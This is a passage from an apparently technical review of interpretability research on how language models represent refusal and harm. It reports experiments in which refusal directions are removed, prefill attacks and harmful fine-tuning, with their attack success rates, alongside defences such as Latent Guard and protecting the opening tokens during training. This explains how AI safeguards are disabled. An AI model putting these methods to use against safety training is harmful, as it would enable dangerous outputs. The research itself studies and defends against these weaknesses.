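A cone doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because perpendicular directions can still affect each other. If r and v are perpendicular and v has length 1, then removing v leaves the component along r unchanged at that layer:

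r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x.

But a neuron in the next layer may read from v and write to r, so removing v can weaken r one layer later. The researchers observed this kind of interference in Gemma-2-2B. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer.

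Several directions came close to this standard and still controlled refusal, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of them together kept raising the attack success rate, and removing four raised it more than removing the difference in means did. Removing the differences in means from several layers together gave no such gain. An adversarial suffix, a string appended to the request, could also suppress one of the independent directions, so input text can affect them. However, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated by intervening on the difference in means, so the directions may be less distinct than the independence test suggests.

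### Models in which one removal is not enough

Some newer models keep refusing after their main refusal direction is removed. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) extracted several directions from each of five Qwen models and measured attack success as more directions were removed.

| Model | None removed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
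| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

The ordinary difference in means did no better on the two largest models, reaching 7% and 6%. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on these models, so the gains from removing more directions in Qwen3-8B are not just the result of damaging the model. In Qwen3-1.7B, however, removing random directions more than doubled attack success, from 22% to 45%.

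Size alone can't explain the resistance, because removing a single direction eliminated most refusals in Qwen 72B, a model from an older generation. Reasoning before answering can't explain it alone either, because the small Qwen3 models also reason, and their refusals were easy to remove.

The secondary directions are harder to interpret. In Qwen3-8B, adding the first direction to harmless requests caused refusals, but adding the second soon produced nonsense, and adding the third, fourth or fifth did almost nothing. Winninger could not tell whether this reflected the structure of refusal or a mistake in the implementation. The attack success rates are also uncertain because they depend on an AI judge whose verdicts can change with its instructions.

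### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline harmless requests, such as those they lack the information or ability to answer, or those that assume the model is human, like a question about its childhood. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

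The directions differed considerably. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. These similarities are weak evidence by themselves of a large shared component, because the team subtracted the mean of the same pool of harmless prompts for 10 of the 11 kinds. If the means for two kinds of refusal are as far from each other as each is from the harmless mean, the three points form an equilateral triangle. The angle between the two differences is then 60 degrees, and its cosine is 0.5 even if the two kinds have nothing in particular in common.

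The interventions are more informative. Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. At the strengths reported, Gemma refused 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. One direction made the model stress that it was not human, another made it say it was confused, and others produced warnings about illegality. Joad and colleagues describe this shared effect on refusal as a single control knob. Strong additions could hide differences between the directions because every rate is close to its maximum, but the team saw much the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals at lower strengths.

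Removing the signal had less uniform effects. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts that each model no longer refused after the removal.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| From requests about the model as a person | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| From a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

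The mixed direction's success is good evidence for a shared component. The low figures for the safety direction are puzzling, because Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal in the same Llama model with a similar direction. Joad and colleagues themselves report that removing the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, while 30% to 50% of refusals remain for incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. The evidence that the mixed direction works better is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much better it works.

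### Refusal features and their backups

Sparse autoencoders can break a direction down into smaller parts, called features. When Joad and colleagues did this for Gemma and Llama, they found a small core of features that recurred across the 11 kinds of refusal, and many others specific to particular topics or styles. This would explain why different directions have similar effects, since each is a different mixture that includes some of the core features.

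Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar division in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for features that influence refusal in each of seven harm categories. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. Suppressing these shared features produced more harmful answers than suppressing the features specific to a category, even within that category. The researchers therefore labelled the shared features "refusal" and the specific ones "harm".

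The team next tested whether the harm features drive the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activation of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of features a hundred times larger reduced it by 5% and 19%. These results are consistent with a chain in which recognising harm leads to refusal. But the team searched only among features that point in nearly the same direction as the refusal direction, so they would have missed any mechanism unrelated to it.

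Suppressing features can also activate others. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) searched the same two models for sets of features whose removal turns a refusal into a harmful answer. It found such sets for 70% of 861 harmful prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Removing the same number of random active features almost never turned a refusal into a harmful answer.

Many of the features in these sets had been inactive on the prompts concerned (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma). When the researchers removed only the active features, the number of prompts on which they succeeded fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though leaving out the inactive ones should have made no difference. They concluded that the inactive features were backups that switch on when earlier features are suppressed, and named them after the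 hydra, which grows new heads when one is cut off.

The backups may not be detecting harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active on special tokens after the removal, nearly all on the token that marks the beginning of the text. Llama processes text from left to right, so its activations on that first token can't contain information about the request. Yeo and colleagues excluded the token because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative. Some of the apparent backups may therefore be side effects of disturbing an unusual token. There is better evidence that the backups matter for refusal in Gemma, which called meditation illegal and refused to discuss it when the researchers artificially activated them.

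Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data share only about 30% of their features. Exact counts of refusal features therefore mean little, but a shared core is more credible because two teams found one with different methods.

### The same direction in other languages

Models appear to use much the same mechanism to refuse in different languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Removing the refusal direction computed from English prompts made models from four families much more willing to answer harmful requests in every language. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, and compliance in most languages approached or exceeded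 90%. The directions from different languages were nearly parallel, which explains why they were interchangeable.

Yoruba was the exception, because the models were already poor at refusing harmful requests in that language. Before any intervention, they answered 57% to 83% of these requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% to 10% in English. Adding a refusal direction also helped less. In Gemma, adding the English direction reduced compliance to zero in most languages but only to 28% in Yoruba.

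Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts in languages other than English. Their own measure doesn't support this well. By that measure, two of the three models separated the prompts better in Yoruba than in German, although the models refused far more reliably in German.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) offers a better explanation. It tested the same three models in 23 languages and found that refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in languages common on the web to 43.9% in rare ones such as Yoruba, Khmer and Amharic. But a direction computed from the common languages distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in the rare ones too. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher along this direction than a random harmless one more than 85%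 of the time.

The scores had shifted downwards. Suppose the network in the toy model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 2.5. Harmful requests in English score 4 and harmless ones score 1, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. If the same requests in Yoruba score 2 and −1, they are just as far apart, but both fall below 2.5 and the model answers both. Adding enough of the direction should then restore refusal, and it often did, though rarer languages needed more. The model still answered some harmful requests, so the shift is only part of the explanation.

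### How one direction can control many parts

Intervening on a single direction can control refusal even if the model computes refusal from many parts, depending on how later layers combine those parts.

Suppose that three features contribute to refusal. Their average activations are (1, 1, 1) on harmful requests and (0, 0, 0) on harmless ones, and the model refuses when they add up to more than 1.5. Adding enough of any one feature causes a refusal. Removing one feature from the harmful average leaves a total of 2, so the model still refuses. The difference in means points equally along all three features, and removing it turns (1, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 0). A single direction then controls refusal completely, even though three features contribute to it. This matches Joad and colleagues' results, where adding any direction caused refusals but only removing the mixed direction was effective against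 refusals of every kind.

Suppose instead that the model refuses when any one feature exceeds 0.8. Removing the same direction turns a harmful request at (2, 0.5, 0.5) into (1, −0.5, −0.5). The total is now zero, so the model would answer under the first rule, but under this one it refuses because the first feature is still above 0.8. Qwen3-8B is closer to following this second rule. Removal experiments are stronger evidence about which rule a model follows, because adding the direction causes refusal under both rules if the push is large enough.

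If refusal depends on a single sum, an attacker who can edit the activations has only one thing to remove, and a prompt only has to push that sum below the threshold. If several parts can each cause a refusal, the attacker has to suppress all of them. A concept cone does not provide this protection, because removing any one of its effective directions is enough to stop refusal. A larger cone therefore gives the attacker more directions to choose from.

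Training may influence which kind of refusal a model learns. Labunets traces the concentration partly to the repetitive openings of the refusals used in training. When a model learns to begin an answer with token t, each training example pushes its final activation towards

w_t − Wp.

Here w_t is the output vector for that token, and Wp is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each token. If every refusal begins with the same word, every example shares the term w_t and pushes in a similar direction.

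To test this, Labunets taught OLMo-2-1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different opening words in the refusals from one to 16, and compared versions that refused about equally often. With more varied openings, the activations behind refusal spread over more dimensions, and removing a single direction had less effect. Labunets used only one small model and did not try removing several directions at once. In Qwen3-8B, removing several directions raised attack success from 20% to 73%, so varied openings may make refusal harder to remove without making it secure.

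## Recognising harm and refusing are represented separately

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their refusal direction represents refusal itself or the harm that usually leads to it. A well-trained model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so an activation that tracks harm also tracks refusal. To tell the two apart, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one behind *SoK*) studied the cases that models get wrong. Their paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

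### Clusters at two tokens

When Zhao and colleagues removed the post-instruction tokens from the prompt, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. The requests had not changed, so part of the process leading to refusal seems to happen at those tokens. The researchers also compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last post-instruction token. By both points, the model has processed the whole request.

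They first formed two clusters from requests that the models handled properly: refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. They then collected two mismatched groups, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. All were plainly worded, with no jailbreaks. For each mismatched request with activation h, they calculated which cluster was closer:

s(h) = sim(h, refused harmful) − sim(h, accepted harmless),

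where sim is cosine similarity. If activations cluster by harm, accepted harmful requests should score above zero and refused harmless ones below it. If they cluster by behaviour, the signs should be reversed.

| Mismatched group | Closer cluster at the last token of the request | Closer cluster at the last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
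| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations clustered by harm at the end of the request, but at the end of the prompt they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. The team also checked the other post-instruction tokens and the tokens just before them, but only the last token of the request showed clustering by harm for both groups in every model.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a model might instead accept a harmful request because, by the end of the prompt, it wrongly represents the request as harmless. The last post-instruction token would then also encode harmfulness, but with mistakes. Clustering can't rule this out, so they then used steering.

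### The reply-inversion test

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1. This low similarity is weak evidence that the two represent different things, because the directions come from different tokens and might differ for that reason alone. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so this effect doesn't distinguish them either.

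In the reply-inversion test, recognising harm and refusing should have opposite effects. Zhao and colleagues describe a request to the model and ask whether the request could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a harmful request calls for a word of agreement and a harmless one for a word that models use in refusals. They illustrate the results with requests about baking a cake and making a bomb.

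| Request | Answer without steering | After steering along the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (steering in reverse) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about harm to "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal. Adding the refusal direction generally leaves the answer for a harmless request at "No", but this is weak evidence because the answer was already "No". The harmful request provides stronger evidence, because adding the refusal direction makes the model deny that a bomb could cause harm. If that direction represented harm, it should have strengthened "Certainly" instead.

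A reader of the researchers' forum post objected that a model that answers "No" here has not refused anything. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No" answers. They added that without the forced choice, the steered model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes says something like "No". The test is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction is not just another refusal direction, but it does not show whether the refusal direction represents a decision to decline or only a tendency to produce certain words.

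A later attempt to repeat the test found firmer causal evidence for some models than for others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a second run that included, as a control, a random direction of the same size. In that run, steering along the harmfulness direction pushed the answers towards "safe".

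### Risk categories, fine-tuning and pretraining

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary from one risk category to another, while refusal directions are more uniform. Yeo and colleagues similarly found that refusal features recur across categories and harm features are more specific. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of Olmo 3 7B, found that the directions for different kinds of harm are related but don't converge on a single direction. Some of this variation is probably due to topic, because the average difference in activations between requests about drugs and harmless requests includes what the model represents about drugs as well as about harm.

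The internal harm signal is also hard to remove by retraining. It remained largely unchanged when the team fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, even though the models then answered those requests.

One reason may be that the two representations have different origins. Reblitz-Richardson compared directions in OLMo-3-7B before and after all the training that follows pretraining. A set of directions for moral content kept a cosine similarity of about 0.76 to their earlier versions, while the refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest counterpart in the base model. Moral content is broader than harm, but the study of Olmo 3 found similar evidence for harm itself. Harmfulness directions from late in pretraining could already modestly steer the finished chat model.

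### Latent Guard

If a model still represents a request as harmful when it fails to refuse, developers could use the harm reading to detect such requests. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts lower the refusal reading but leave the harm reading high. Their detector, Latent Guard, classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content.

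That gap is unusually large. Across all the jailbreak methods tested, the researchers describe Latent Guard only as comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard also missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts. Accuracy on harmful prompts doesn't measure false alarms, although the researchers report that Latent Guard did well on harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The persuasion prompts were designed to get past a model's refusal, and an attacker who knew about the guard would try to get past it too.

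A newer detector uses how the harm reading changes from layer to layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports that it achieves an average F1 score of 89.3 out of 100 on OLMo2-7B across eight sets of prompts. F1 penalises both missed harm and false alarms, so it is more demanding than accuracy on harmful prompts alone.

### Separate but connected

Other papers report a similar separation. *HARC* (2026), which proposes training that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, finds them separate in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, they diverge most in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Harm was weakly readable in the middle layers, while the size of the change that accompanies refusal grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The cosine similarity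 between that change and the harmfulness direction never exceeded 0.10. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) calls the two representations "partially distinct" in attacks spread over several messages.

Low similarity between two signals doesn't make them independent, as with the perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma-2-2B. If a model refuses because it has recognised harm, some later layer must connect recognition to refusal. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this connection with 100 ambiguous prompts, including one about how to silence someone. Half the prompts were for stories and half for instructions. They steered three models along a direction for recognising harm, then recorded how often each model interpreted a prompt in a harmful sense and how it then responded.

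| Model | Prompts taken in a harmful sense | Share of those refused | Share of those answered with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% | 6.2% |

In Mistral and Qwen, a harmful interpretation nearly always led to a refusal, although Wu and colleagues describe the separation between recognising harm and refusing as universal. Only Llama's results fit the paper's title, and the prompts may explain even those. A model should not refuse a grim story about a dog, and the researchers note that the prompts did not clearly break any rule.

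They also switched off the attention heads they had identified as critical for refusal, then amplified the recognition signal. The model never refused. This is weak evidence that recognition doesn't cause refusal, because switching off those heads would prevent refusal even if recognition were its only cause.

Adding the refusal direction to harmless instructions almost reversed the ranking of models. Llama refused 96% of one set, Mistral 42% and Qwen 18%. For Mistral and Qwen, then, making the model represent an instruction as harmful caused refusal more reliably than adding the refusal direction.

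### What a harm probe detects

All these results depend on a direction or probe meant to detect harm. Harmful requests tend to differ from harmless ones in vocabulary and phrasing, so a probe can detect those differences instead of harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were almost always over 99% accurate on prompts from the datasets used in training. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, no probe's accuracy exceeded 31%.

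The information may still be present despite this collapse. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a result near zero means the probe labelled nearly all of them harmless. That can happen if the probe's scores for all requests shift downwards while harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, as Aziz and colleagues found in rare languages.

The team's other experiments are harder to dismiss. The researchers replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the grammar, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8–37% of the resulting requests as harmless. Accuracy recovered to 83–100% when the researchers rephrased the same harmless content. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, and uses no language model activations, also scored 84–100% on the original task.

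These probes mostly used the last layer, and their training data made the shortcuts easy to learn. Zhao and colleagues' mismatched groups are a better test. Models often refuse harmless requests because of alarming words. These requests still clustered with other harmless ones at the last token of the request, so alarming words alone can't explain the result.

A probe trained on a narrow set of prompts may also learn to recognise their subject rather than their harmfulness. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, and almost all had high accuracy. But each probe learned from ten harmful prompts of one kind and ten ordinary ones, so recognising the subject would often have been enough to tell them apart.

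Encoded requests allow a particularly strict check, because a model can't recognise harm in text that it can't decode. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a probe that appeared to work on 14 encodings according to a standard statistical test. The paper claims success on only two, after comparing the probe's performance with a case in which decoding was impossible. It also withdraws an attempt to use a probe to tell whether encoding disrupts the recognition of harm or the later use of that recognition.

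### Whether the model uses the information

Even a probe that detects harm itself shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to refuse. In a parallel case, *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* reports that models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters have a direction that separates answerable questions from impossible ones, such as what the cotangent of −540° is, but answer the impossible ones anyway.

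To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson applied activation patching to 42 pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgements. Swapping activations between the requests in a pair changed both the model's refusal signal and its moral-judgement signal. He then swapped only the part of the activations that lay along a few moral directions. The table shows how much of the full swap's effect this reproduced in OLMo-3-7B.

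| Moral directions swapped | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect on moral judgement | 5% | 46% | 59% | 66% |
| Share of the effect on refusal | 3% | 27% | 22% | 24% |

Swapping the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. OLMo therefore seems to use its harm signal when it refuses, but little of the other moral information it uses to judge right and wrong. Most of what drives refusal remains unidentified. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo refused only about 17% of even the most serious requests on the study's severity scale.

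In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of that on judgement, while the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. If refusal in Llama depends on a wider range of information, pushing along one direction may not be enough to trigger it, which could also help explain Wu and colleagues' result. Judgement and refusal are also less separate in Llama than in OLMo. Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy at moral judgement from 0.75 to 0.60, but changed OLMo's by only 0.02.

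Such differences may arise partly by chance, not only from how each company designs and trains its models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 1-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs the same safety training and measured how often each one failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt. The patterns of failure had a correlation of 0.984 for two copies of the same pretraining run, compared with 0.811 for two runs on the same data with different random seeds. Most mechanistic studies examine one released version of each model, so they can't show whether another run of the same training would have connected harm to refusal in the same way.

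## Why safety training mostly affects the first words of an answer

A model that recognises harm and would normally refuse may still give a harmful answer if something changes the answer's first few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) calls this weakness shallow safety alignment, because safety training changes the model's output probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of an answer. "Shallow" refers to position in the answer, not to the network's layers. Training can make small changes throughout the weights, as DPO did in the toxicity studies, and still mainly affect the opening.

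### How far into an answer the training reaches

Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. When Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". To test the effect of these words alone, the researchers made the base versions of both models begin their answers with them. GPT-4 then judged whether the completed answers were harmful.

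| Fixed opening | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

In ordinary text, people who begin by refusing a request rarely go on to help, and the base models had learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few refusal words more likely at the start of its answer.

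To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models token by token. They needed harmful answers for this, which they generated with a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position k in an answer they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions:

D_k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) log [π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k)].

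Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and the sum runs over every possible next token v. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions.

Suppose a model can only refuse or help. At the start of the answer, the base model refuses with probability 0.3 and the aligned model with probability 0.99. The divergence between the two models is 0.99 log(0.99/0.3) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.7), or about 1.14. A few words into a harmful answer, the base model's probability of refusing is still 0.3, but the aligned model's is only 0.4, and the divergence drops to about 0.02.

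The real models followed this pattern, with a much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a gentler decline in Llama-3.1-8B, from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within twenty tokens, so training had also changed the later predictions, though less.

The KL divergence measures how much the predictions changed but, as Qi and colleagues point out, not whether they became safer. A chat model has also learned to follow instructions, and any difference between aligned and base models may fade as an answer gets longer, whether or not it relates to safety. Experiments that change the opening of the answer give better evidence that the pattern matters for safety.

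### What happens when the opening changes

Suppose that an aligned model gives a compliant opening to a harmful request 1% of the time, that 60% of those openings lead to a harmful answer, and that a refusing opening never does. The chance of a harmful answer is then

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harm | compliant opening) = 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006.

A tester who asks once gets a harmful answer 0.6% of the time. An attacker who fixes a compliant opening no longer depends on the model producing one, and succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who can't fix the opening but can draw 100 answers has about a 45% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰).

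Suppose further training of the same kind halves the chance of a compliant opening. The chance of a harmful answer falls to 0.3% for a single answer, and the chance of at least one in 100 answers falls to about 26%. Prefilling still succeeds 60% of the time because the training hasn't changed how likely the model is to continue with a harmful answer after a compliant opening.

Qi and colleagues measured the effect of prefilling by starting Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first tokens of a harmful answer. Five tokens gave an attack success rate of 42.1%, ten gave 51.5% and forty gave 57.0%, so most of the effect came from the first five. Varying only the random sampling settings produced harmful answers to 54.9% of the same requests. Adversarial suffixes can exploit the same weakness through the prompt, because the programs that search for them usually try to make a compliant opening more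 likely.

Newer and larger open-weight models have the same weakness. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models from six providers on 179 harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In five of the six large recent models they highlight, the best single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests. With all 23 kinds available, success approached 100% for nearly every model, except the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, at 75%. Larger models within a family were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

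The attacker had five attempts with each kind of prefill, which raises these success rates. Struppek and colleagues therefore also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. In that test, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests, so prefilling adds less for that model than its near-perfect success rate suggests. Most of the other large models resisted repeated requests much better.

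Shallow alignment also helps explain why a little fine-tuning can undo refusal. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps of training, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss on each token is −log p, so in the invented example the loss is 4.6 for a compliant opening and 0.5 for the harmful continuation. Training changes the model's predictions most where the loss is high. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the loss, the gradients and the resulting changes in prediction were also largest at the first few tokens.

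If the opening is what fine-tuning destroys, protecting it should preserve refusal even while the rest of the answer is free to change. Qi and colleagues tested this with a training objective that weights the gradient at position t by

w_t = 2σ(β_t [log π_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)]),

where σ is the logistic function and π is the model in training. At the beginning the two models agree and the weight is 1. As π raises a token's probability above the aligned model's, the weight shrinks, and it shrinks faster when β_t is large. For the second to fifth tokens they set β_t to 2, so a twentyfold rise in probability reduces the weight to about 0.005. After the fifth token β_t was 0.1, and the same rise leaves the weight at 0.85.

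Ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate to 88.9%, while fine-tuning with the protected opening raised it only to 4.6%. In Gemma-7B the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. With the protected opening, both models still learned harmless tasks about as well as before, though Llama lost some of its gain on school mathematics (37.4% instead of 41.7%). These results are stronger evidence than the KL measurements that refusal depends on the opening. Protecting the opening works as a safeguard only when a company runs the fine-tuning for its customers, because someone who holds the weights can choose a different objective.

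### Why training stops at the opening

Safety training mostly affects the first words of an answer partly because its data rarely covers what should follow a harmful opening. People writing example answers for supervised fine-tuning have no reason to begin helping with a bomb and then refuse. RLHF scores only answers that the model itself produces, so once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, training can rarely penalise what it would say after a harmful opening.

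Preference data may add to the problem. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the differences between preferred and rejected answers are often concentrated in the early tokens.

Gradients provide a second explanation. A network computes a score for every possible token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push on that word is 0.95. Once the answer has begun "I cannot fulfill your", the model may already give "request" a probability of 0.99, and the push is 0.01. The model learned to finish refusals during pretraining, so safety training changes little after the opening.

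Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) formalized and proved this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue whatever kind of answer is already under way. Their proof assumes that beyond some position the base model gives every correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. Under this assumption, the later tokens' contribution to the gradient shrinks in proportion to √ε, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Later predictions therefore stay close to the base model's if the total amount of training is small enough.

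The assumption is much stronger than the evidence for it. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to about 0.5. At that probability, the gradient on the correct token's score would still be half its maximum. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. Later tokens probably receive smaller gradients than the opening tokens, but not negligible ones, and a refusal has many more later tokens than opening ones.

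Even strong gradients on later tokens wouldn't solve the problem, because in supervised fine-tuning those tokens always follow a refusing opening. The model learns to continue a refusal, but not to abandon a harmful answer it has started.

DPO trains on harmful answers, as the rejected half of each pair. But its loss depends only on the total probability of each answer. DPO multiplies the gradient of every token by 1 − σ(m), where m measures how far training has already separated the two answers. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when m is zero. If a change to the opening alone raises m to 5, the factor falls to 0.007, and the later tokens of the harmful answer receive almost no further correction.

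Bach and colleagues explained the gradients differently in November 2025. They argue that early tokens have shorter chains of dependence and influence all later predictions, so training reinforces them repeatedly. This explanation is less convincing because a transformer passes every token through the same number of layers and uses the same weights at every position, so it has no separate set of "early" weights to reinforce.

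They also counted the tokens that the base model considers more likely than the aligned model does, and treated these as signs of incomplete training. Most were punctuation and formatting. But such tokens must exist wherever two models' predictions differ, because raising some probabilities lowers others. Penalising them while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated its answers cut the success of a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little effect on most tests of ability. The penalty also raised the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10, several times its level after the original training. The result shows that a strong enough push away from the base model can stop prefill attacks, but not that these tokens caused the weakness.

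A third analysis suggests that the first words matter only because the answer is usually decided there. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that training concentrates on the positions that determine whether an answer will be harmful, and that the gradient vanishes after them. The decision could therefore come later if the training data placed it later. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the request in writing before deciding whether to comply. Its divergence from the untrained model was spread over the assessment, peaked around the token that announces the decision, and faded afterwards.

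### What happens inside a prefilled answer

If prefilling works because language models continue what they have begun, a model without safety training should depend on the opening in the same way. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this on four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A short agreeable prefill reduced refusal of harmful requests from at least 98% to at most 5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3-mini (3.8B), and from 63% to zero in SmolLM2-1.7B. The prefill was somewhat less effective in two larger models, reducing refusal from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

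Kwon also trained a probe to detect harm from the last token of the prompt. The requests that the four smaller models now answered had average scores of 0.91 to 0.98, about as high as those of the requests they had refused without the prefill. Words placed in the answer can't affect activations in the prompt, so the attack could not have changed these scores, as Kwon acknowledges. The scores therefore don't prove that the attack leaves the recognition of harm intact, but they do show that the models weren't answering only those requests whose harm they had missed.

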